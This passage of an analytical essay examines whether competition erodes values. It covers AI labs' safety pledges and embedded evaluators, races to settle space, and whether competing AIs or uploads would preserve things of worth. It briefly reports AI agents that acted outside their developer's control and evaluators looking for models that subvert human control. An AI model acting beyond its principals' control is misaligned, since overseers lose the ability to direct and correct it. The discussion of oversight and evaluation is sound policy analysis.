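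Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes came closer to testing selection in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Their agents could give away resources that were worth more to the recipient than to the giver, and the strategies of the highest scorers passed to the next generation. Cooperation grew in groups of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not in groups of OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the same rules can favour generosity or stinginess, depending on which model is competing. But each group consisted of copies of one model, so the experiment didn't test the worry that generous agents may not survive among stingy ones.

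### AI developers and their promises

Some of the companies competing to build AI have publicly promised to put safety ahead of winning. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped this pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy, Semafor reported. Under the new policy, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

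This is close to what the theory predicts, because a lead allows an actor to hold back without falling behind. Anthropic hadn't necessarily come to care less about safety. If one developer pauses and the others carry on, the pause may achieve very little, so even a company that cared only about safety might drop such a pledge. A company that mainly wanted revenue might drop it too, and give the same explanation. Outsiders would therefore find it hard to tell whether the company had lost the value or only suppressed it, a distinction Bostrom makes. One sign would be whether the company paused once it had the lead.

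Seven months later, two rivals moved towards restraint. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI models. He also committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer with roughly an employee's access. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the same commitment for his company that day. Later that month, both companies and four others signed a White House document promising to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes these steps as voluntary.

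Competition made the promise harder to keep, because an evaluator who sees enough to judge a model's risks also sees things that a rival would pay for. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors, and one measure under discussion would have barred anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

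Anthropic then partly met its commitment. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remained off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

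Anthropic's other partners have less freedom. Evaluators in the lowest of its three access tiers need its approval to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic already ran a joint business group with its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, and would pay for Accenture's evaluations. A group of evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter. Anthropic's announcement of the partnership, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

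The agreements OpenAI announced with four evaluators in mid-November are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will first examine a single large training run, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor training. OpenAI says evaluators will receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code and training data. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI calls this only a first phase.

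Critics have compared the agreements with what Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) finds the programme much more restrictive than "employee level" access. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that they cannot read the company's internal messages and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. It also quotes three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired and who considered the programme a retreat from the pledge. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can often approve the members of the evaluators' teams and choose which staff they may talk to.

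So a burdensome promise spread from one rival to another within a day, which is the opposite of what a simple race to the bottom would produce. The actual access given to evaluators spread much less completely. This is what one would expect if the companies compete for the trust of customers, employees and politicians, who can easily see whether a company has evaluators but not how much the evaluators are allowed to do. Yet the two companies had similar fears about trade secrets and gave different amounts of access, so competition evidently left them some choice.

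Developers meanwhile lose more progress by slowing down than they used to. On 5 November, METR published a separate study of Anthropic's internal research. It estimated that the company's models had been improving since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* sets this against Amodei's essay, but the acceleration began almost a year before he wrote it, so the estimate doesn't show whether the company slowed down afterwards. It does suggest that a developer now loses about twice as much progress from a month's pause as it would have a year earlier. Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down, in which case any one company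 would avoid most of that loss relative to its rivals.

### Why a few years tell us little

Selection through unequal growth takes many doublings, and these companies have not competed for long enough. Suppose two firms differ only in that one spends a tenth of its gains on caution. If the less cautious firm grows by 5% a year, the cautious one is only about 2% smaller after four years. If the less cautious firm triples every year, the cautious one is still about 64% as large after four years. That gap would matter, but one popular product or one bad lawsuit could easily hide or reverse it.

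There are also too few leading developers to separate the effect of caution from the effects of talent, timing and access to money. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has gone out of business for being too careful or too careless. The changes in 2026 were in what each company decided to do. In the earlier rule for average spending, they belong in the last term, which covers changes within actors, not in the term for unequal growth. The Anthropic case suggests that leaders can reverse such decisions within months, whereas a shift in who owns the world's wealth would be much harder to undo.

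The setting also differs from a multipolar future. These companies answer to governments that could regulate them, and their behaviour reflects this. OpenAI linked its new programme to the White House document, and ITPro reports that California sued the company the same week over a series of incidents in which its AI agents acted outside its control. Those incidents also show that the companies' AI is not reliably aligned. Much of their safety spending protects them from their own products, so it is partly an ordinary business expense. A company whose AI was reliably aligned could stop that spending without losing anything that people valued for its own sake.

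## Would a race for space waste what it is run for?

If competition erodes values anywhere, it should do so in a race to settle space. Settlement could take millions of years, giving selection far more time to act than a few years of rivalry between AI companies would. No government could easily restrain settlers moving away from it at close to the speed of light.

A race for the cosmic commons could go wrong by using up most of the value at stake, or by wasting very little but letting power-maximisers take the rest. Suppose the music-loving country and its neighbour race to an oilfield, and each spends a third of the field's value on getting there. If they then split the field, they have wasted two-thirds of its value, but the music-lovers have as much oil as their neighbour. If they instead spend almost nothing on the race and the neighbour claims the whole field, the music-lovers get no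 oil.

### How the frontier selects for speed

In his 1998 model, Hanson pictures space as a desert dotted with "oases", which are stars or other concentrations of useful matter. A "seed" lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which later launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an unreached oasis, so each one goes to the first seed that lands there.

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson argues that such claims would become unenforceable against distant settlers once growth and invention slow down in the home system. While the home system is still growing and inventing things quickly, it can send a richer and better-equipped expedition after anyone who breaks its rules. After the slowdown, settlers who are far enough away can ignore it, because it can no longer catch up with them to punish or reward them.

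Hanson also assumes that colonists have different preferences, pass them on and act independently, so everyone at the front eventually comes from the fastest lineages.

An example with made-up numbers shows why the fastest lineages fly far between stops, even though most of their seeds die. Suppose a colony can launch 1,000 seeds after growing for a century, the seeds fly at half the speed of light, and half of those still flying die every ten light-years. If the seeds stop after ten light-years, about 500 survive, but the lineage has taken 120 years to go that far. If they stop after 100 light-years, only about one survives, but the lineage has covered that distance in 300 years, which is four times as fast.

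In general, let x be the distance from one colony to the next and T the time between their landings. T includes the time a colony spends growing as well as the flight. Let N be the number of seeds a colony launches and A the number it must launch for one to arrive, on average. Colonists at the front then

maximise x ÷ T, subject to N ÷ A ≥ 1.

Colonies can choose how long to grow, how far and how fast their seeds fly, and how many resources to put into making each seed "hard", meaning resistant to collisions and breakdowns. If more than one seed per colony survived on average, the lineage could have launched earlier or flown farther without dying out. So at a stable frontier, an average of one seed from each colony survives to found another.

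Hardness is very valuable in these conditions. If the colony in the example could halve its seeds' death rate per light-year, it would need to launch only about 32 seeds instead of 1,000, so it could use about thirty times the resources on each one and still break even. Hanson calculates that a trillion plain seeds are worth the same as a million seeds that are twice as hard, or a thousand that are four times as hard.

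If the death rate per light-year is constant, even the fastest colonists stay and grow until local growth starts to slow, because until then waiting adds seeds quickly enough to justify the delay. Hanson infers that colonists with these preferences would not leave our solar system in earnest until its economic growth had begun to slow.

But they would have very few resources to spend on non-competitive values. A colony at the front spends little on luxuries and ignores what will happen to its oasis after the seeds have gone. Hanson claims only that there is at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now.

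### What the wildfire leaves

In Hanson's model of "burning the cosmic commons," a frontier colony wastes most of what it uses, because it puts nearly everything it has gathered into seeds and nearly all of them die on the way. But it uses only what it can turn into seeds quickly. Collecting most of a star's light, or extracting much of its mass, might take too long for colonists who want to keep up with the front. Hanson compares them to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning tree trunks mostly untouched.

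The model was meant to explain unused resources. Astronomers had surveyed 230 nearby stars like the Sun and found that surrounding matter intercepted less than 1% of each star's light. Hanson showed that a wave of settlers could have passed through our part of the galaxy long ago and left most stars looking untouched, along with a few oases, like ours, that no seed had ever reached. The survey therefore doesn't establish that no civilisation ever spread here.

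He did not estimate how much of the total settlers could use up quickly, and it could be a tiny fraction. A colony that used all of a Sun-like star's light for a thousand years and then left would have used about a ten-millionth of the light the star emits over ten billion years. But a star turns less than a thousandth of its mass into light during its life. If settlers found a quick way to turn matter directly into energy, they could use up the rest of the mass too.

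Hanson also considers later, slower waves of colonists who want resources that the first wave found too slow to exploit. If a second wave starts from the same place and moves at 79% of the speed of the first, it will have reached about half the volume that the first has at any given time. These colonists could have very different preferences from those at the front, so the model doesn't determine whether they would cultivate the remaining resources or use them up.

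### What speed costs

Moving faster costs more and more as a probe approaches the speed of light, c. The kinetic energy of a probe, as a multiple of the energy contained in its own mass, is

1 ÷ √(1 − v²/c²) − 1,

where v is its speed. At 0.99c this is about 6.1, so launching a one-kilogram probe takes as much energy as converting 6.1 kilograms of matter completely into energy.

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, adds the cost of stopping. A probe that brakes with a rocket has to carry the fuel with it, and the launcher has to accelerate that fuel as well. Even with a perfect rocket that turns all its fuel into light, the launch mass per kilogram of payload rises steeply with speed. Combining his braking formula with the one above gives a simple result. The total mass and energy needed to deliver one kilogram, at rest, is

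1 ÷ (1 − v/c) kilograms.

The table shows both costs and how much later than light a probe would arrive after travelling 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of our galaxy.

| Speed | Kinetic energy ÷ rest energy | Kilograms used per kilogram delivered | Arrival after light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9c | 1.3 | 10 | 11,000 years |
| 0.99c | 6.1 | 100 | 1,010 years |
| 0.999c | 21.4 | 1,000 | 100 years |
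| 0.9999c | 69.7 | 10,000 | 10 years |

Going from 0.99c to 0.999c takes 3.5 times as much kinetic energy, or ten times as much energy and material once braking is included, and the probe arrives only 0.9% sooner. A settler with no rivals would rarely find this worthwhile. But 0.9% of the travel time across the galaxy is about 900 years, and a rival that arrives 900 years earlier gets the star. Racers may therefore spend resources on speed that does almost nothing to increase the total amount settled.

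A blog post, *[Crosspost] Relativistic Colonization*, argues that racers would burn a large share of the resources within reach, perhaps most of them. Its author imagines probes that collect matter and copy themselves without stopping. Such a probe must accelerate any matter it uses to its own speed by throwing other matter backwards. The discarded matter is then much harder for anyone else to use. A faster probe needs more matter to get the same amount of usable energy, so the fastest probes would do the most damage.

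One commenter replied that gathering fuel in this way would take a huge amount of energy and slow the probe down. The commenter added that when a probe is already close to the speed of light, small detours matter more than small gains in speed. A probe travelling at 0.999c loses its advantage over one at 0.99c if its route is 0.9% longer. The author agreed that detours would matter but thought that a probe could stop for fuel rarely enough to average more than 0.9c. Probes would then compete to make as few stops as possible, so they would burn fewer places. The author is not sure how much usable energy would remain in the exhaust, so the claim that most resources would be lost is a conjecture.

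### How much would racers burn?

Sandberg asks how a civilisation could settle everything within a huge sphere as quickly as possible. It would want every probe to arrive at the same moment, because any energy that made a nearby probe arrive early would do more good on a distant one. He calculates that the civilisation should put about 27% of its launch budget into the probes themselves and burn the other 73% to accelerate them. (His energy formula actually seems to give about 42% and 58%, but the difference hardly affects his conclusion.)

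Burning most of the resources available for launch would sacrifice little compared with what a settler could gain. By Sandberg's figures, the mass and energy of one solar system could send about 5 × 10^19 kilograms of probes to each of ten billion stars in our galaxy. They could also send at least several thousand tonnes to every star in the reachable universe, of which he assumes there are about 10^22. A settler that burned its entire home system would use only one part in 10^22 of what it stood to gain.

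Competition could push spending well above this, but physical limits may stop racers from turning more and more energy into speed. On Sandberg's rough measure, hitting a 2.5-microgram grain of dust could break every chemical bond in a 30-gram probe at about 0.13c, whereas a probe of about 75 kilograms could absorb the same impact at 0.999c. Interstellar gas also heats the probe. A one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at about 0.997c, and a long, thin cylinder at about 0.99995c. Heavier shielding helps with dust, but eventually more energy adds hardly any speed.

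Even if better materials removed these limits, Sandberg doubts that acceleration would use up much of the universe. He considers a probe so fast that the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang would start to create particles when it hit the probe. Launching it would take about a hundred million times the resources of a launch that a single solar system could easily support, which is still only about one part in 10^14 of the reachable stars.

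Racers who had reached the highest practical speed could still send more probes. Sandberg compares these to lottery tickets, because each one adds a chance of arriving first if the others fail. He warns that sending more probes could in principle use up any amount of resources.

A standard economic model of contests shows how bad this could get. Suppose two equal rivals want a star system worth V, and each wins with a probability equal to its share of all the probes sent. If one spends a and the other spends b, the first can expect to gain

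V × a ÷ (a + b) − a.

When both rivals spend V/4, neither can do better by spending more or less, and together they use up half the prize's value, V. With n equal rivals, the share used up is (n − 1)/n, which is 90% for ten rivals.

Rivals can waste only the resources they already have. If ten rivals share one solar system and send probes directly to ten billion others, they can lose at most the system they started with, which is a ten-billionth of what they are competing for. The loss could be enormous if settlers moved in short hops, because they could then use much of each new system's resources to compete for the next one.

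The disagreement between Hanson and Sandberg therefore depends largely on the number of hops. Hanson assumes that no seed can travel a million light-years quickly and reliably, so the fastest lineages stop often. Sandberg expects fewer and longer voyages, which would mean fewer generations of competition. His estimates suggest that asteroids and comets are too sparse to be a serious hazard even on a trip across the galaxy. He is less sure about dust, because recent measurements suggest there may be more large grains than astronomers had thought.

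Voyages between galaxies would probably include some stops even without a race. As the universe expands, a coasting probe gradually slows relative to the galaxies around it. A probe launched at half the speed of light could eventually reach about 4 billion light-years without stopping, or about 7.5 billion if it stopped every billion years to refuel and accelerate again. These stops would use few resources, because only one probe, or a few including spares, would have to accelerate each time. The voyage would also involve perhaps a few dozen generations, compared with a thousand to cross our galaxy in hops of 100 light-years.

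Competition may also reward settlers who avoid wasting effort. Hanson suggests that an intense race could favour "threads", groups of related colonies that agree not to send seeds to the same oasis. A thread would lose resources to congestion only along its borders with other threads, so it would spread faster than a group whose members competed for the same oases. The ten rivals in the contest model might therefore become two or three large alliances, which would waste less.

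Sandberg concludes that large-scale settlement need not waste significant resources, but he does not think this makes an unplanned race safe. Settlers who have lost contact with one another cannot easily agree on new rules, so bad rules, or none, could lead to great losses later. He is particularly worried that conflict would make people use resources too soon. A civilisation that mainly wants to run computations can do far more with the same energy after the universe has cooled. He puts the possible loss from using everything early at a factor of 10^30, much larger than any plausible loss from acceleration. This loss matters only to people who would be content to wait an extremely long time, and a settler who feared that a neighbour would take its stars might not dare to wait.

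*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a forum post about the governance of space, is much more pessimistic. Its author is about 90% confident that unchecked competition for the galaxy would be a moral catastrophe and squander humanity's potential. The post's concerns are mainly wars between star systems, values that drift apart, and the growing chance that one of a billion independent civilisations will do something that harms all the others, rather than fuel. Sandberg's calculation does not address these concerns, since he assumes that nobody can profitably seize a system that someone else has claimed.

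### Who would own the rest?

A race that wastes almost nothing can still have a very unequal result. In Sandberg's simplest case, two groups start from the same place with the same technology, and each knows what the other is doing. The richer group can send a slightly faster probe to every target the poorer one chooses, so it wins them all. A group with 51% of the initial resources could end up with nearly everything. But if both can reach the highest practical speed, being richer no longer guarantees an earlier arrival, and the poorer group has a real chance at each star.

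Better planning can also make up for having fewer resources. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sends probes at 0.83c to a target 200 light-years away, which arrive after 240 years. The other group, with 20%, can manage only 0.55c and would take 361 years. But if it first settles nearby stars and uses their resources to launch faster probes, it can arrive after 214 years. It has to spend between seven and forty years gathering resources. The richer group loses only because it made the mistake of not taking the nearby stars itself.

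None of this depends on what either group values, unless some values make their holders slower. If they do, a racer only 1% slower than its rival may lose almost every distant star, because whoever reaches a star first takes all of it. That loss is much larger than in the earlier wealth calculation, where an actor that spent 1% of its income on things like music kept nearly half its relative wealth even after growth on a cosmic scale.

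Carl Shulman addressed this worry in a 2012 reply to Hanson. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to expand at about the same time. The "Eudaimonians" want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, and the "Locusts" only want to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could expand almost exactly as fast, because they could use the same strategy until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies and only then start creating happy people. This is the strategy-stealing assumption applied to space.

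The Eudaimonians' probes would have to carry some extra information, but Shulman thought this would hardly slow them down. Any probe that can settle a star already needs an AI, star maps and a vast library of technical knowledge. Instructions to create good lives at the end might add a billionth to the amount of data, and the data might be a small part of the probe's total mass. He guessed that the extra load would slow the probe by perhaps a trillionth. After ten billion light-years, it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind and arrive about four days late. Collisions and the uneven spacing of stars would affect arrival times far more.

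According to Shulman, the expansion of the universe means that probes can only ever reach galaxies within a few billion light-years, so selection does not have enough time to turn a tiny handicap into a large one. A handicap of one trillionth would matter if the race could go on forever. After a trillion trillion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light-years behind, and the Locusts would have surrounded them.

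On this argument, patience would protect the Eudaimonians' share from the start, but it would prevent waste only in the later stages of the race. Shulman expected Locusts who had fallen behind to take apart whole solar systems for a tiny chance of catching up. He thought the Eudaimonians would do some of the same things early on, because expanding faster would eventually give them more stars to use for good lives. They would have less and less reason to do so as the accessible universe filled up, and they would not burn the last oases at all.

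Hanson largely agreed in a comment on Shulman's argument. He accepted that a group with a large share of the initial frontier could end up with a large share of whatever resources the race had not burned, if it first competed as aggressively as everyone else. But he thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. This is a strong reply if AI is reliably aligned, because a probe that faithfully follows its instructions for ten billion years doesn't have to resist temptation. If engineers can't make a probe's goals that stable, Hanson's objection still applies.

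The Eudaimonians might be able to build the fastest possible probes long before they knew what they wanted to do with the stars. Shulman suggested that the probes could be instructed to obey later orders from home. Orders sent at the speed of light would eventually catch up with the probes, unless the Eudaimonians waited so long that cosmic expansion had put the farthest ones out of reach.

A delay before launch may matter less than it seems while technology is still improving. Sandberg calculates that over a billion light-years, travelling faster by one billionth of the speed of light makes up for waiting a year. A group that spent ten years thinking would lose nothing if its probes became faster by a hundred-millionth of the speed of light in the meantime. Once technology had stopped improving, the same group would arrive ten years late everywhere and could lose any star that a rival wanted.

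Another commenter doubted that anyone would launch probes to make strangers happy, because the builders would get nothing out of it. Shulman answered that sending the first probes would require mobilising huge resources, and that mindless expansion is not an exciting cause. Probes that would eventually create something people valued might attract more support. This is plausible if the project needs the support of millions, but less so if a single rich power-maximiser could pay for the first launch.

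Colonists at the front can also affect who owns the regions behind it. Hanson notes that a lineage can stay competitive for a long time even if it occasionally leaves a few people behind at an old oasis. Those settlers could develop the oasis, send seeds to deserted oases nearby and fill the region with life. If invading a settled oasis takes more resources than it is worth, as Hanson assumes, each lineage's share of the region depends on its share of the frontier multiplied by the fraction of oases where it leaves settlers.

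Suppose power-maximisers make up 90% of the frontier and leave settlers at 1% of their oases, while garden-lovers make up 10% and leave settlers at half of theirs. The garden-lovers would end up with about 85% of the region. Competition at the frontier only weakly discourages leaving settlers behind, so Hanson thinks how often the winners do it could be fairly arbitrary. In his model, then, the most ruthless colonists could win the race and still own very little of the territory they passed through.

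Tomasik accepts that Shulman's reasoning makes it plausible that some altruism will survive. He still expects altruists to be a minority, since egoists can be just as patient. He also thinks selection may remove the emotions behind much of today's kindness, leaving mainly the altruists who plan far ahead. As a starting point, he guesses that the balance between selfish and altruistic forces in the far future will roughly resemble the balance among powerful people now. He distrusts theoretical arguments for a more dramatic change, since it is often easy to construct a convincing argument for the opposite conclusion.

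If Shulman is right that good values barely slow an actor down, the initial shares matter more than anything that happens on the way. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* suggests that someone might settle those shares before any probe leaves the Solar System. An actor that used solar power to build more solar collectors might have about 80 times its original collecting area after four years of rapid growth. A rival that started then would need about 80 times the original investment to catch up. These are one author's rough estimates, but anyone who gained control of most of the Sun's energy this way could decide who launched probes and what instructions they carried.

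## Would the winners' world contain anything of value?

So far, every star that goes to a power-maximiser instead of a garden-lover has counted as a complete loss. The true loss depends on what the power-maximiser does with it. Suppose power-maximisers end up with 90% of everything, and let v be the value of an average star in their hands divided by its value in the garden-lovers' hands. Compared with a world that garden-lovers own entirely, the fraction of value lost is

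0.9 × (1 − v).

If v is zero, the loss is 90%. If v is a half, the loss is 45%, and if v is close to one, it hardly matters who wins. But v could be negative, because the winners' stars might be full of suffering. If v is below about −0.11, that suffering outweighs all the good in the garden-lovers' remaining tenth.

With aligned AI, the first winners would be people, or governments and firms that people run, and many of them would love their children and enjoy music. Competition would not force them to give up their own lives. The uploaded owner in the earlier example held a ten-billionth of the Sun's output. Staying alive would take less than a trillionth of her income, which is far too little to slow her growth.

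But one happy owner is a small amount of value compared with what a galaxy could hold. Most of the thinking would happen in the machines that worked for her. In Forethought's *Consciousness and Competition*, an interview from November 2025, Carlsmith very roughly estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took more computation than a human brain performs in 10,000 years. So v depends mostly on whether these machines have lives worth living, and on what their owners eventually become.

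### Two rich worlds that might be worth little

Bostrom describes two futures in which evolution keeps producing greater complexity and intelligence but loses what people value.

In the first, whose inhabitants he calls the Mindless Outsourcers, engineers learn to separate an uploaded mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. An upload rents an arithmetic module instead of knowing arithmetic itself, then a language module, and finally one that scans its goals and runs its life. Modules that meet a common standard work together more easily, so they earn more. Uploads that insist on doing things for themselves gradually lose out. The economy might end up made of complex systems that are nothing like human minds and feel nothing.

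Bostrom compares these systems to companies and states. A multinational company is in some ways more complex than a person, but few people think it has feelings beyond those of its staff, and people feel no guilt about closing it when it stops being useful. A civilisation that contained only such things could be very rich and have nobody in it to benefit. Bostrom would consider this a disaster because the machines had no feelings of their own, not because silicon had replaced neurons.

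This scenario assumes that minds become more valuable when split into separate modules. Bostrom admits that a maths module might work well only with a language module designed for it. Economists explain that firms hire staff instead of buying every task from outsiders partly because finding, bargaining with and checking suppliers is expensive. Similar difficulties in coordinating modules might keep minds whole. But human brains developed under limits that would not apply to uploads. Uploads could copy a skill or send signals between minds at high speed, so it would be a coincidence if the most efficient bundle of skills still looked like a human mind.

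Outsourcing a skill does not necessarily remove experience, since someone who uses a calculator is as conscious as someone who does sums in her head. But nobody knows which functions consciousness depends on. If it depends on many functions sharing information within one mind, as some theories hold, an upload could lose it by outsourcing those functions one at a time, even if each step seemed harmless. The loss might go unnoticed, because the upload's outsourced language module could keep describing feelings that no longer existed.

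In Bostrom's other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers are still conscious, but the activities that give life much of its meaning, such as humour, love, games, dancing, friendship and scientific discovery, have become rare or disappeared. People enjoy these because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but in future the most successful way of life might be endless repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some economic measure.

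Such workers might still be happy. Hanson expects people living near subsistence to be basically happy, and a designer might make a mind that enjoyed working out the eighth decimal place. Someone who thinks only feelings matter could then give this world a high v, while someone who thinks a good life also needs friendship and variety would give it a low one, even if the workers were content.

### Would art survive as a signal?

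People do things with no obvious practical use, such as dancing, telling jokes, writing poetry and dressing up. Bostrom notes that our Pleistocene ancestors had such habits too, so they aren't just a product of modern wealth. One explanation is that they are costly signals. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can bear, so a peahen that prefers large tails tends to get a healthy mate. Similarly, wit is evidence of a quick mind, and a Moon landing shows a state's rivals what its engineers can do. If future minds still had to prove their qualities to one another, competition might preserve play and art, and perhaps consciousness.

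One of Bostrom's three answers to this is that many displays in nature exist to attract mates, which minds that reproduce by copying themselves don't need. This answer doesn't cover displays aimed at allies, customers and enemies.

He also expects future minds to have cheaper ways to prove their qualities. A bank deciding on a loan checks the applicant's accounts rather than judging his wealth by his watch, and future minds might similarly let an auditor inspect them directly. A reliable signal has to be expensive to fake, but it can be cheap for an honest sender. Suppose three minds start with equal wealth. One spends a tenth of its income on singing to prove its fitness, another proves the same thing through audits that cost a thousandth of its income, and the third is a power-maximiser that spends nothing on either. By the time the power-maximiser has grown a millionfold, the singer has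 25% of the power-maximiser's wealth and the audited mind has 99%.

Audits may not replace every display, because an auditor also sees secrets. AI developers worried about embedded evaluators for this reason. Rivals afraid to let anyone inspect them might keep relying on displays.

Bostrom's remaining answer is that a costly display may have no value in itself. In the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, a people of the American Northwest, rival chiefs publicly destroyed vast amounts of their own wealth. Macho posturing that ends in gang violence is also a signal. If displays survived mainly between distrustful rivals, they would probably resemble military parades more than poetry.

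### Can harsh competition produce kindness?

In his talk, Millidge makes the bolder claim that if harsh competition produced human kindness, competition among AIs might also produce values we would recognise. Affection and friendship give animals allies when they are in trouble. Play and curiosity help them explore. Anger makes people punish cheats, and envy makes them resist anyone who is becoming too powerful. Societies then turn these drives into ideas such as duty, honour and charity, and teach them to each new generation.

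On this account, values can exist without a break from competition like the "dreamtime" Hanson thinks we live in. Millidge thinks that without pressure, values mostly drift at random, and that few of the values they could drift toward are good.

He begins with plankton, which come in a great many kinds even though they compete under Malthusian conditions in an ocean that is much the same everywhere. One reason a single super-plankton hasn't replaced all the others is *frequency-dependent selection*, in which a type's success depends on how common it is. When one species spreads, others gain by specialising against it.

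A standard model from evolutionary biology shows how this can stop an aggressive type from taking over. Suppose animals meet in pairs over food worth 4. Some are fighters. The rest are yielders, which back down from a fighter but share equally with each other. When two fighters meet, one gets the food and the other suffers an injury that costs it 10, so each gets −3 on average. The payoffs are:

| | Against a fighter | Against a yielder |
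|---|---|---|
| A fighter gets | −3 | 4 |
| A yielder gets | 0 | 2 |

Fighters do better than yielders when fighters are rare, because they nearly always meet yielders, and worse when fighters are common, because they keep injuring one another. The two types do equally well when fighters make up 40% of the population, so selection preserves both.

This balance depends on fighting being harmful enough. If an injury subtracted only 3, two fighters would average 0.5 each. Fighting would then always do better than yielding, and the yielders would die out. Even where many types survive, they may differ only in their methods. The yielders in the model want food as much as the fighters do. Similarly, a galaxy of power-maximisers could contain raiders, builders, traders and parasites that all wanted power, and none that wanted a garden for its own sake.

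Millidge's argument therefore rests mainly on cooperation. Groups can usually beat lone individuals. He regards liberalism as a technique for forming large groups, because it lets people trade despite disagreeing about religion or politics. Liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

Even selfish agents have a reason to cooperate if they expect to meet again. Suppose two traders each gain 3 from an honest deal. A trader who cheats an honest partner gains 5 once, but after that neither trusts the other and each gets 1 per round. A trader does at least as well by staying honest if the chance of another round is always at least one half.

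Cooperation does not evolve everywhere, and Millidge lists six conditions for it to produce values like ours. He also considers how advanced AIs might differ from humans on each condition.

| Condition | How it helps | How advanced AIs might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Others can band together against a bully | Some might be far more capable than the rest |
| Positive-sum interactions | Both sides gain from trade | An AI with only one goal has less to trade |
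| Cheating that agents have to police | Honesty and loyalty become useful | They might read each other's minds and make cheating impossible |
| Memory and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | They would probably remember more, for longer |
| Communication | Agents can negotiate | They might send each other whole mental states |
| Limited computation | Simple rules such as "do not steal" save effort | They might calculate the best move every time |

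Advanced AIs would likely cooperate, perhaps far more than humans do, because they would have better memory and communication. Millidge suggests that ancient empires stopped growing largely because rulers such as the pharaohs had to rely on generals and tax collectors with ambitions of their own. An AI could send a copy of itself instead. AIs might even merge into "super-minds", much as single cells once joined to form animals.

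But some of the changes that would make cooperation easier would also make human values less useful. Trust matters among people because they can lie. AIs that could read each other's plans would not need it. People also follow a rule against stealing partly because they can't work out the consequences of every possible theft. An AI that could do so might conclude that stealing almost never benefited it, and so refrain from stealing without having any objection to theft. Millidge accepts that such AIs could have a civilisation without values in the sense moral philosophers mean.

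According to one commenter on the talk, an agent doesn't have to be superintelligent to drop habits that stop being useful. People do this all the time. A child who gets lifts from her parents stops asking once she has a better way to travel. The commenter thinks cooperation based on habit or calculation is just as fragile, because it ends soon after betrayal becomes advantageous. Real friendship requires caring about the friend for his own sake. Evolution gave humans this kind of affection, perhaps because genes can't adjust behavior from day to day, so lasting feelings had to guide it. A mind that can revise its plans at any time has less need of such feelings. Millidge's argument therefore gives a good reason to expect competing AIs to act like friends, but a much weaker one to expect them to care about each other.

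In reply to critics, Millidge conceded that competition does not always produce goodness and that cooperation among AIs might exclude humans. He claims that competition can produce goodness, and that it did so in human evolution.

If AI is aligned, his conditions apply first to the people and governments that control it, since they set the AIs' goals. These actors already meet most of the conditions. Equal power is the one they seem most likely to lose, because small differences in growth can eventually produce huge differences in wealth.

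### Which good things does power require?

Carlsmith instead asks what power-maximisers could not do without. He regrets calling them "locusts" because the word dismisses them as pests and enemies. It is also misleading, since he doesn't expect them to be mindless. Locusts, which strip a field without planning for the next one, and cancer, which kills its host, don't build spaceships. Someone in his audience suggested that a superintelligence might do best by releasing a blight in every galaxy it reached. Carlsmith allowed that something unintelligent could get ahead in some circumstances, but he thinks the winners of a long contest between clever rivals would probably have to be very intelligent.

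The winners' other qualities are harder to predict, because qualities that have always occurred together may separate under enough competitive pressure. Competition could eliminate something good if some possible design would be just as capable without it. Carlsmith gives the example of a company that keeps holidays only because its human workers need rest, and would abolish them if it could build workers that never got tired.

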